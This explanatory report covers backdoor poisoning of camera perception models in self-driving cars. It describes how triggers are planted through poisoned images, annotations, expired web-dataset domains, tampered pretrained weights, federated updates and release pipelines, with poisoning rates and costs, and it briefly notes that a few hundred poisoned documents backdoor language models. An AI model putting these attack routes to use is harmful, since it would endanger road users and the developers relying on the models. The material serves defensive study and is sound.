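# Backdoor poisoning of camera perception models through training data and malicious updates

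## Camera perception, its training, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Most backdoor research concerns image models, which self-driving and driver-assistance cars depend on to perceive the road. The trigger might be an object at the roadside, and the planted behaviour might be failing to report a pedestrian or reporting a straight lane line as curved. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering training examples (data poisoning) or by altering the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts (model poisoning).

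### From pixels to brakes

A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels many times a second, and a perception model turns that grid into output the rest of the software can use. The simplest kind, a classifier, takes a picture of a road sign and outputs one class, such as stop, yield or speed limit, from a fixed list. An object detector takes the whole scene and outputs a set of boxes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, represents each detection by the position of the box, the class of the object inside it and a confidence score. A lane detector outputs the course of the lane lines. Some newer models output a path for the car as a row of points to drive through.

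*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) matches several of these outputs to their uses: lane detection feeds lane keeping and planning, sign recognition feeds speed control, and traffic-light recognition feeds right-of-way decisions. Cameras are the main sensors for signs and lights, which are small and depend on colour and symbols. Lidar (laser ranging) and radar add geometry but are far better at locating a sign than reading it.

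In the classical design, these outputs pass through a chain of modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Perception finds and classifies objects, prediction forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds, planning picks a trajectory for the car, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, and Khan and colleagues attribute the spread of perception errors to this reliance. Suppose the detector returns no box for a pedestrian. Prediction then doesn't forecast the pedestrian's movement, planning treats the lane as clear, and control holds the speed, even though all three modules are working as designed.

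Some cars now replace such a chain with an end-to-end system, which learns the whole route from sensor input to driving action as one problem. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced the entire stack with a single neural network. They also report that Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's combine cameras with lidar and radar. The term "end-to-end" is used loosely, though. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential systems called end-to-end still compute intermediate pictures of the scene, such as a view from above, and train them to serve the final plan.

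Companies disagree about how much of this structure to keep. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the company's model also produces explicit objects and road elements, which allow safety checks while the car drives. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned of the risks of relying on single end-to-end systems. When a backdoored detector in a chain produces a wrong box or misses one, other software can at least compare its boxes with the radar's, whereas in a single network the corrupted output may be the car's planned path.

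### How a perception model learns

Most of these models come from supervised learning. The developer collects images and pairs each one with an annotation, the answer the model ought to give. For a detector, the annotations are boxes that people or other software have drawn. For a driving model they can be recordings of what a human driver did with the wheel and pedals at that moment. A loss function then measures how far the model's answer lies from the annotation, and training looks for the weights that make the total loss small. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning, write this (in slightly different symbols) as

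$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its annotation and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so developers use gradient descent. For a small batch of images, the computer works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. Nothing in the formula separates an honest pair from a planted one. A poisoned example is one more term in the sum, and gradient descent works to reduce it like any other.

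Before training, the developer sets aside some annotated images as a validation set. After training, the developer uses the model's accuracy on these images to estimate its accuracy on the road.

Most teams start with a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images, rather than with random weights, and train it further on their own task. This step is known as fine-tuning. It works because the early layers of an image network respond to edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. Gu and colleagues estimated in 2017 that fine-tuning takes a few hours on one graphics processor, while training from scratch takes weeks on many. However, whoever produced the original weights has also influenced the final model.

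Federated learning spreads training over many parties. A round begins when a server sends the current shared model to its clients, which in driving are usually vehicles, fleets or companies. Each client trains the model on its own images and sends back only the resulting change in weights, called its update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and starts the next round. The images never leave the clients, and this privacy is much of the appeal for carmakers. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes federated learning as exchanging models instead of sensitive data over the networks that link vehicles.

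The same privacy leaves the server with little to inspect. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an attacker who runs a client may well control its images, its annotations and the update it sends, but has access to only a small slice of the total data. Some federated systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that masks each update so that the server receives only the sum and can't screen individual updates.

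### Two conditions

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside trainer for a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on the customer's validation set reaches some target $a^{*}$. Write $f_{b}$ for the model that a malicious trainer delivers and $f_{h}$ for the one that an honest trainer would have delivered. The first condition for a backdoor is that the model passes the customer's test:

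$$\mathrm{Acc}(f_{b},\,D_{\text{valid}})\;\geq\;a^{*}$$

The second concerns inputs with the trigger. Let $P(x)=1$ when image $x$ contains it and $P(x)=0$ otherwise, and let $l(x)$ be the class the attacker wants. Then

$$f_{b}(x)=l(x)\neq f_{h}(x)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ with }P(x)=1$$

In their best-known example, $P$ picks out stop signs with a particular sticker, and $l$ is "speed limit". But $P$ can be any property of an image a network can learn to recognise, including an object in the background or an arrangement of several objects. The "for every" is an ideal, since real backdoors work on some share of triggered images, which experimenters measure.

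One set of weights can both classify ordinary signs correctly and respond to a trigger. Gu and colleagues explain this by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot add a second network because the customer has fixed the architecture, so the attacker must use poisoned training to make the same weights do both jobs. Large networks have enough capacity for this. People build them to recognise visual properties and respond to each in a particular way, so Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed neural networks' other weaknesses.

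### What a backdoor is not

Several other attacks can also make a vision model fail, and which defences can work depends on the type of attack. The usual reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 100-2 E2025. Its categories, in this report's terms, are as follows.

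| Attack | What the attacker alters | Which inputs go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input, after training has ended | The altered inputs |
| Availability poisoning | Training data or weights | Inputs of all kinds |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data or weights | A few inputs chosen beforehand, with no trigger |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data or weights, and later the input | Any input that contains the trigger |

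An adversarial example exploits a flaw in a model whose training was not tampered with. It can look like a backdoor trigger, since either may be a sticker on a stop sign. But the adversarial sticker needs a pattern computed to fool the network, while a backdoor attacker can choose any sticker and tamper with training so that the model responds to it. Goldblum and colleagues add that a single trigger is meant to work on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data. Adversarial patterns that work this broadly exist, but they are less effective.

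In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall. The crudest method is label flipping, which attaches wrong annotations to training images. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning can usually be detected from ordinary performance figures. Targeted poisoning is narrower. The attacker might want the model to misclassify one particular photograph without changing its other predictions. Researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where each altered image still looks correctly annotated, because an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert a few mislabeled copies of the target photograph.

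According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at deployment. For a car, controlling the deployment data means getting the trigger in front of the camera. Control of the training data is not always necessary, however, because NIST also notes that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training code instead, particularly where a company has outsourced training. NIST lists model poisoning as a separate category, although it is named for its method and the other categories are named for their results. A malicious client in federated learning can use model poisoning to wreck the shared model, flip a few chosen predictions or install a backdoor.

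### Why a good validation score proves little

Two numbers follow from the two conditions. Clean performance is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a classifier with target class $t$, and with $T(x)$ for image $x$ after someone has added the trigger, they are

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Pr\big[f(x)=y\big],\qquad \text{attack success rate}=\Pr\big[f(T(x))=t\,\big|\,y\neq t\big]$$

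The restriction $y\neq t$ on the right comes from *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula without it. The omission matters because, if a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class, a model with no backdoor that classifies every image correctly scores 10% without the restriction and 0% with it.

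The invented figures below compare test results for a clean sign classifier and a backdoored one. The validation set has 1,000 photographs, none with the trigger. The last two rows come from another 200 photographs of stop signs with the trigger.

| Photographs | Model | Output "stop" | Output "speed limit" | Output "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stop signs | Honest | 194 | 2 | 4 |
| 200 stop signs | Backdoored | 193 | 3 | 4 |
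| 300 speed limit signs | Honest | 1 | 293 | 6 |
| 300 speed limit signs | Backdoored | 1 | 292 | 7 |
| 500 other signs | Honest | 3 | 5 | 492 |
| 500 other signs | Backdoored | 3 | 5 | 492 |
| 200 stop signs with trigger | Honest | 190 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 stop signs with trigger | Backdoored | 6 | 190 | 4 |

On the validation set, the clean model classifies 979 photographs correctly (97.9%) and the backdoored model 977 (97.7%). Two clean training runs could easily differ by that much. The attack success rate is 190 out of 200, or 95%, but the tester can't compute it without the last row, which only someone who knows the trigger can produce.

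A larger validation set of the same kind doesn't help. Even if one photograph in a thousand happened to contain the trigger, the backdoor would lower the overall score by about a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker has reason to choose a trigger that rare because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, users will become suspicious of the model's odd behaviour if the trigger is common in normal operation.

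A backdoor can succeed almost every time with little loss of clean accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on small grey images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with poisoning rates (the share of training examples altered) of 5%, 10% and 20%. With a small white square as the trigger, the attack success rate never fell below 96.7%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on the digits and fell by at most 3.3 on the clothing. Label flipping at the 20% rate lowered the logistic regression classifier's accuracy by 7.05 points on the digits and 5 on the clothing. Rejecting every model that lost four or more points would have caught both of those label-flipped models but none of the eighteen backdoored ones.

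However, label flipping barely affected a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its score fell by less than one point at every rate, so a steady score does not even prove that nobody tampered with the labels. The experiment used tiny images and three classifiers, none of them a neural network, so it illustrates the principle but does not estimate the effect on a vehicle.

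Perception models that output more than a class need broader definitions of clean performance and attack success rate. For an object detector, clean performance is usually mean average precision (mAP), an overall score across classes and confidence thresholds. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images in which the intended fault occurs, which can be a missing bounding box or a wrong class. A 90% rate for missing boxes is not comparable with a 90% rate for wrong classes. Neither mAP nor the attack success rate measures how often accidents happen. If a detector misses a pedestrian in every other triggered frame, the attack success rate is 50%, but the car may still brake in time.

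## How an attacker can reach the training of a vehicle's vision model

Several parties handle a vision model or its training data before the model reaches a car. One records the road footage, another draws bounding boxes around the objects in it, a third may have trained the starting weights, and the carmaker delivers the finished file from its servers. Any of them could plant a backdoor, and so could an outsider who breaks into one of their systems. Research on poisoning has mostly not examined how attackers gain this access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that a vast literature assumes the attacker can already modify the training data and studies the effects.

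### Suppliers, annotators and data loggers

A company that sells annotated road footage has the most control over it. The seller can edit the images, the annotations or both. It needs to know only the task and the annotation format, because a trigger planted through data is meant to work on whatever model the customer trains. The survey *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a version for object detectors in which the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and alters their bounding boxes. The trained model then misses the targeted objects.

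An annotator who works for a contractor usually can't edit the pixels, but can still plant a backdoor by using an object already in the footage as the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes attacks triggered by a red car or a pair of glasses. The attacker leaves the images unchanged and mislabels a small fraction of those that contain the object. On real roads a red car would be a poor trigger, because it would set off the backdoor every few minutes, including during testing. The annotator needs an object that is rare in traffic but common enough in the footage for the model to learn it. Researchers have also attacked lane detection with only an annotator's access.

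Reviewers who recheck a sample of the annotations are the people most likely to notice the tampering. If they recheck a random 1% of all images and the attacker has altered 200, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered image is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. But the reviewer sees only one missing box in that image, and honest annotators leave out boxes too. A clean-label attack leaves no wrong annotation to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they consider these attacks more realistic because the attacker doesn't have to control the labels.

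An attacker can also compromise the data loggers, the computers that record sensor output in a carmaker's test fleet. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara et al., USENIX Security 2026) names compromised loggers as one of two realistic ways to poison a carmaker's data, the other being corrupted suppliers or shared repositories. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds an attacker who intercepts the data pipeline during collection. Both attackers change the images before anyone annotates them. The annotators then label what they see in the altered images, which mostly limits the attacker to clean-label attacks. Driving models that learn from a human driver's recorded steering and braking are an exception, because a single compromised logger can falsify both the images and the recorded controls that serve as their labels.

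This attacker has to know the logger's software and roughly which footage the developer keeps for training. Engineers could notice the alteration by comparing the camera's recording with the lidar or radar from the same drive, if the change is large enough to make them disagree. A checksum that the developer computes after the recording doesn't help, because it will match the altered file.

### Images from the open web

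The best evidence on what an attacker needs to gain access comes from public datasets. Many are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone can then buy one and serve a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one image and the later user gets another. The attacker needs no information beyond the published list, but can't edit the captions or add entries.

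The researchers priced the expired domains behind ten datasets, including LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned web images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day of its release, COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000, because it had taken nearly a year to collect. The researchers also bought a few domains per dataset and returned a "not found" error to every request. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

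The researchers trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy, a poisoning rate of 0.00025%. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene worked more than 90% of the time. Both attacks are targeted poisoning, with no trigger. For backdoors, the paper relies on earlier experiments in which rates as low as 0.001% were enough for some attacks, and at least one of those also let the attacker rewrite the captions.

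Three of the ten datasets hold photographs of faces and the other seven hold captioned web images. None consists of driving footage, so a carmaker that trains only on its own recordings isn't exposed through them. A developer may be exposed if it starts from a general-purpose model trained on web images. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called BadEncoder, which plants a backdoor in a pretrained image encoder. The backdoor then carries over to several tasks that developers later build on that encoder. An attack that begins with a lapsed domain could therefore plausibly reach a car, but Carlini and colleagues did not test the whole route.

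The researchers propose that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted similar integrity checks, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Maintainers may be reluctant because websites often resize and re-encode images. By April 2022, 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images differed measurably from the originals, though the researchers found nothing malicious among the domains they sampled. A developer who required exact matches would have discarded over 40% of the data. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still listed securing such datasets as work to be done.

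### Weights from someone else

A company that trains a model for a customer controls the data, the code and the weights. Gu and colleagues considered an attacker with this control in 2017. Vassilev and colleagues add that an outside trainer, such as a cloud service, can hide a backdoor in the structure of the network. The trainer needs to know little beyond the task and the accuracy target.

An attacker who publishes pretrained weights has a harder job, because customers will train them further in ways the attacker has to guess. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors designed to survive when the customer retrains only the last few layers on clean data. The attacker doesn't have to be the original developer. Reese and colleagues describe an early attack that trained a backdoor into a finished model without the original dataset, using substitute training data generated from the model itself.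 They also recount a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered language model under a name that resembled the genuine one. In another case they describe, the security company Wiz found flaws in the model-hosting site Hugging Face that could have let intruders modify other people's models, so even a model downloaded from an honest publisher could have contained a backdoor.

Only the customer is in a position to notice a backdoor, and the validation score won't reveal it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording where data came from, checking the integrity of weights, searching for triggers, and testing whether a backdoor persists after fine-tuning. It also covers the same risks in adapters, small files of extra weights that developers add to a large model.

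A malicious client in federated learning holds little of the training data, but it knows the model well because it receives the current shared version every round. If the backdoor it plants survives averaging with honest updates, every vehicle in the scheme receives it. The server's operator might notice an odd update, unless the scheme uses secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. This threat matters only to the extent that carmakers use federated learning.

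The last point of attack comes after training, when an intruder in the carmaker's build system or over-the-air delivery servers can replace the finished weights with backdoored ones. The intruder has to know the model's format and get past the checks on the file, but can use the trigger as soon as cars install the altered release. An attacker who supplies poisoned data may wait months for the next model and can't be sure that the developer kept the poisoned examples.

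From all of these positions, the attacker or an accomplice still has to get the trigger in front of a camera.

| Attacker | Can change | Must know | How the trigger appears later | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Images and annotations | The task and annotation format | Any object or pattern planted in the images | Reviewers who recheck samples |
| Annotator | Annotations only | The annotation rules and what the footage contains | An object that already occurs in the footage | Reviewers who recheck samples |
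| Owner of web addresses in a public dataset | Images, but not captions | The published list | An object or printed pattern like the one in the web images | Users who compare hashes |
| Intruder in a test-fleet logger | Recorded images, sometimes recorded driving as well | The logger's software and how the developer selects footage | An object that resembles what the intruder put in the recordings | Engineers who compare sensors |
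| Outside trainer or publisher of weights | Weights, and often data and code | The task, and how customers fine-tune | Any trigger that survives fine-tuning | The customer, with inspection tools |
| Federated client | Its own data and its update | The shared model, which the server supplies | Any trigger that survives averaging | The server's operator, unless secure aggregation hides the update |
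| Intruder in the release process | Finished weights | The model's format and a way past the file checks | Any trigger, soon after release | The car, if the file changed after signing, and otherwise the developer |

### What a signature proves

Carmakers protect software updates with code signing. The developer computes a hash of the finished file and signs it with a private key. The car computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes even one model weight after signing, the hashes differ and the car rejects the file. Code signing is a good defence against tampering in transit, as long as the private key stays secret. It does not detect a backdoor introduced by poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the file when the developer signs it, so the signature is valid.

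Vehicle regulation follows the same pattern. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes rules that a vehicle type must meet for approval in the countries that apply them. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity and lists threats that carmakers have to consider, including forged over-the-air software updates, theft of the provider's cryptographic keys, and software that someone corrupts before an otherwise intact update process begins. A backdoored model fits the last of these well. The regulation lists secure update procedures as the remedy for both this threat and forged updates, but a secure procedure would still deliver software that was corrupted beforehand.

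Other parts of the regulation come closer to covering poisoned training data. Carmakers have to manage risks from suppliers, and the threat list includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, for which the remedy is cybersecurity best practice in development. UNECE also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. Carmakers must also assess any relevant risk that isn't on the list, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about poisoned training data. It doesn't have to, because the regulation never mentions machine learning or training data. The authority's own vehicle tests are meant to verify the security measures the carmaker has documented.

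UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates. According to the testing company UL, it requires carmakers to establish the integrity and authenticity of the software and the update, and to check that an update is compatible with the vehicle's configuration. The software firm itemis says carmakers also need up-to-date proof of the software version on each type of vehicle they have sold. If someone found a backdoor, these requirements would help the carmaker identify which cars to fix and fix them securely.

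### Attacks that need no access to training

A car whose vision model was trained without tampering can still be attacked while it drives. Adversarial patches are the best-known method. An attacker can also interfere with the camera, and Cao and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment that blinded one with bright light. If cars share what they perceive by radio, an attacker can send false messages. The attacker might impersonate another vehicle or pretend to be many vehicles at once, and UNECE lists both as threats. Authentication is a more direct remedy here, because the false message did not come from the vehicle it names.

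Because a backdoor's trigger also arrives through the camera, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* classifies a backdoor by where the attacker implanted it and records separately what carries the trigger. If a sticker on a stop sign makes a car's vision model misclassify the sign, investigators can test the same sign on a comparable model trained on data known to be clean. If that model also misclassifies the sign, the sticker is probably an adversarial example. If it classifies the sign correctly, the suspect model's training is worth investigating.

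The test isn't conclusive, though. Reese and colleagues found that models trained on clean data can learn false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, and that outsiders may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. Two clean models may have different shortcuts, so a failure in only one of them doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it.

### A poisoned controller behind a clean vision model

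*BADControl* sits right on this boundary. Burbano and colleagues left the vision model alone and poisoned the data that engineers use to tune the controller, the software that turns a plan into steering, throttle and braking. One common type, the PID controller, computes each command $u_k$ from the current error $e_k$ (for example, how far the gap to the car ahead is from the desired gap), its sum over time and its rate of change:

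$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

Here $T_s$ is the time between measurements, and tuning means choosing the three numbers $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. Engineers can calculate them from recordings of the vehicle's behaviour. The researchers altered part of such recordings by small amounts so that the tuned system would overreact to one particular rhythm. The quantity they maximised was

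$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\,\sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

the largest factor by which the controlled car amplifies a disturbance, over all frequencies $\omega$. They also required the controller to remain stable, so that it would behave normally in routine tests.

In the adaptive cruise control experiment, the trigger was a car that sped up and slowed down in that rhythm. An ordinary car behind it did the same, and the victim's car, third in line, reacted too late and too strongly. When the attacker accelerated hard, every simulated attack ended in a crash. With gentler acceleration, the crash rate was 33% for the PID controller and 78% for a second common type, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Cars with clean controllers never crashed. The attack also worked on small robot vehicles in a laboratory.

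In the lane-keeping experiment, patches on the road made the lane detector's readings oscillate. The car crossed the lane marking by 62% of its width with a poisoned PID controller and by 43% with a poisoned LQR controller. The figure for clean controllers was 0% by design, because the researchers chose the weakest disturbance that would bring a clean car to the marking. The result is therefore better read as a measure of how much the poisoning amplifies the effect of the patches. The lane-keeping attack needs a run-time attack on vision as well as the poisoned controller, whereas the cruise control attack deceives no sensor.

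Burbano and colleagues then ran Acero, a tool that searches for dangerous driving manoeuvres, 30 times on each controller. It found one crash for the PID controller and none for the other. At every step Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to colliding, whereas this attack has to let the danger decrease before it increases again. The simulated victims had no anomaly detection or evasive response, which might have prevented some of the crashes. Still, the vision model had no backdoor, so inspecting it for one would have found nothing.

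### Real incidents

There is no publicly documented case of anyone outside research planting a backdoor in a vehicle through its training data, its weights or an update. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over training. The cases they list involve Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016. All three kept learning from material that strangers sent in. A vision model that a carmaker retrains on new fleet footage also keeps learning, but strangers have far fewer chances to contribute data.

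Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used their method. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not appearing in the wild, and that their programme's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when run on models from public repositories. They also mention allegations that a ByteDance intern sabotaged model training by manipulating code and, in 2019, that former Tesla engineers had stolen Autopilot source code. Neither case involved a backdoor, but insiders with such access could plant one without breaking in.

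The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence than it looks that none has happened. If a backdoor caused a crash, investigators would find that the detector had missed a pedestrian, which also happens with models that have no backdoor. Unless they kept the camera images and thought to test the objects in them one by one, they would have little reason to suspect the training data.

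## How poisoned examples install a trigger

To plant a backdoor, an attacker who can alter training data selects some of the images, adds the trigger to them, and changes their annotations to the output the trigger should produce. The developer then trains the model as usual. Gu and colleagues picked images at random, added altered copies of them to the training set, and retrained the network. In their stop-sign example, the copies had the sticker and the annotation "speed limit".

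Training on this mixture minimises a sum with two parts. Let $C$ be the clean examples and $P$ the images that the attacker chose to copy. As before, $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants:

$$\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{clean loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{x\in P}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)}_{\text{poisoned loss}}$$

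In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) write much the same objective with averages instead of sums. The average clean loss has weight $1-\varphi$ and the average poisoned loss has weight $\varphi$, the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the clean loss counts 99 times as much as the poisoned loss. This imbalance does little to protect the model, since the two losses barely conflict and one set of model parameters can make both small.

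### A classifier with one spare input

A logistic classifier, about the simplest model that outputs a probability, shows why a few examples are enough. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score $s$, and converts the score into the probability $p$ that the image shows a stop sign:

$$s=w^{\top}x+vz,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $x$ holds the ordinary inputs and $w$ their weights. The extra input $z$ is 0 in every clean image and 1 in every poisoned one, and its weight $v$ starts at 0. With the usual loss for this model, one image changes the loss with respect to $v$ at the rate

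$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v}=(p-y)\,z$$

where $y$ is 1 if the annotation is "stop" and 0 otherwise. For a clean image $z=0$, so the gradient is zero whatever the model outputs, and clean images have no influence on $v$. For a poisoned stop sign, $z=1$ and $y=0$. The gradient is then $p$, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers $v$ every time it uses that image.

Suppose an ordinary stop sign scores +4, which gives "stop" a probability of 98%. If training brings the trigger's weight $v$ to −8, the same sign with the trigger scores $4-8=-4$, and the probability of "stop" falls to about 2%. Without the trigger, the score is still +4 because $-8\times 0=0$, so accuracy on clean images doesn't change.

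In real training, the poisoned images also push down the ordinary weights at first, because a lower score for red octagons would also reduce the loss on those images. The correctly labeled stop signs push those weights back up, and the disturbance fades as $v$ becomes negative enough to fit the poisoned annotations.

The number of poisoned images can matter more than their share. If a developer doubles the clean data and again goes through the whole set thirty times, training still uses each poisoned image thirty times, and $v$ ends up about the same even though the poisoning rate has halved. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved more generally that where clean data leave some feature unused, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the number of clean ones. The attacker may not have to find the unused feature, because a random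 pattern works in a linear model with enough spare dimensions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same behaviour in experiments on language models. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text.

The share still matters if the developer uses weight decay, a common penalty that pulls every weight towards zero at every step, including the steps on clean images. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^{2}$, the weight $v$ settles where the push from the poisoned images equals the pull of the penalty:

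$$\varphi\,p=\lambda\,|v|$$

where $p$ is now the probability of "stop" for a sign with the trigger. Take $\lambda=0.0002$ and keep the plain sign's score at +4. A poisoning rate of 0.16% then brings the triggered sign to a score of 0, a coin toss. At 1%, $v$ settles near −6 and the probability of "stop" is about 12%. So the backdoor has a threshold, but a low one.

### What changes in a deep network

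A deep network has to compute from the pixels whether a sticker is present, and the poisoned examples have to train it to do so. Gu and colleagues saw the result of this training in a network that classified handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner. Some of the filters in its first layer (small grids of weights slid across the image) responded specifically to the trigger.

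They found no such filters in a network for road signs, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons correspond to $z$. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer classifiers, where the channels that carry a conventional backdoor are barely active on clean images.

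Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them, tend to spread a feature over many neurons. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, therefore looked for a direction, a fixed combination of neuron activations. They subtracted the activations for a clean image from those for its triggered copy and averaged the difference over many pairs. Then they altered the weights so that the model could no longer add anything to its activations along that direction. Across 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor resisted removal for one type of trigger on one dataset. The method requires knowing the trigger in advance, so it isn't a defence, but the results are good evidence that the backdoor depends mostly on a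 single learned feature.

Unlike the spare input in the logistic example, a deep network's trigger feature depends on weights that ordinary features also use. Planting it can therefore slightly disturb performance on clean images, and later training on clean images can damage the feature.

A backdoor is also hard to tell apart from the features a network is supposed to learn. A network that associates octagons with "stop" has learned the same kind of rule as one that associates a sticker with "speed limit". Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about the training data. Their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which is often reasonable because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than a bird or a truck. But *Anti-Backdoor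 Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) shows that an attacker can weaken this signal by putting different triggers in different poisoned images. The model then took longer to fit those images, and they looked more like clean ones. The defence proposed in that paper still worked.

### The first demonstrations

Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

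| Accuracy (%) | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The detector backdoored with the bomb trigger was 12 points less accurate than the honest detector on clean speed limit signs (second row), the class to which the attacker had added mislabelled stop signs. The averages would have reassured most customers, but one who checked each class separately and knew what to expect from an honest detector could have become suspicious.

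The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a trigger added to image files could also work on a real object, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate how often it would work from a moving car.

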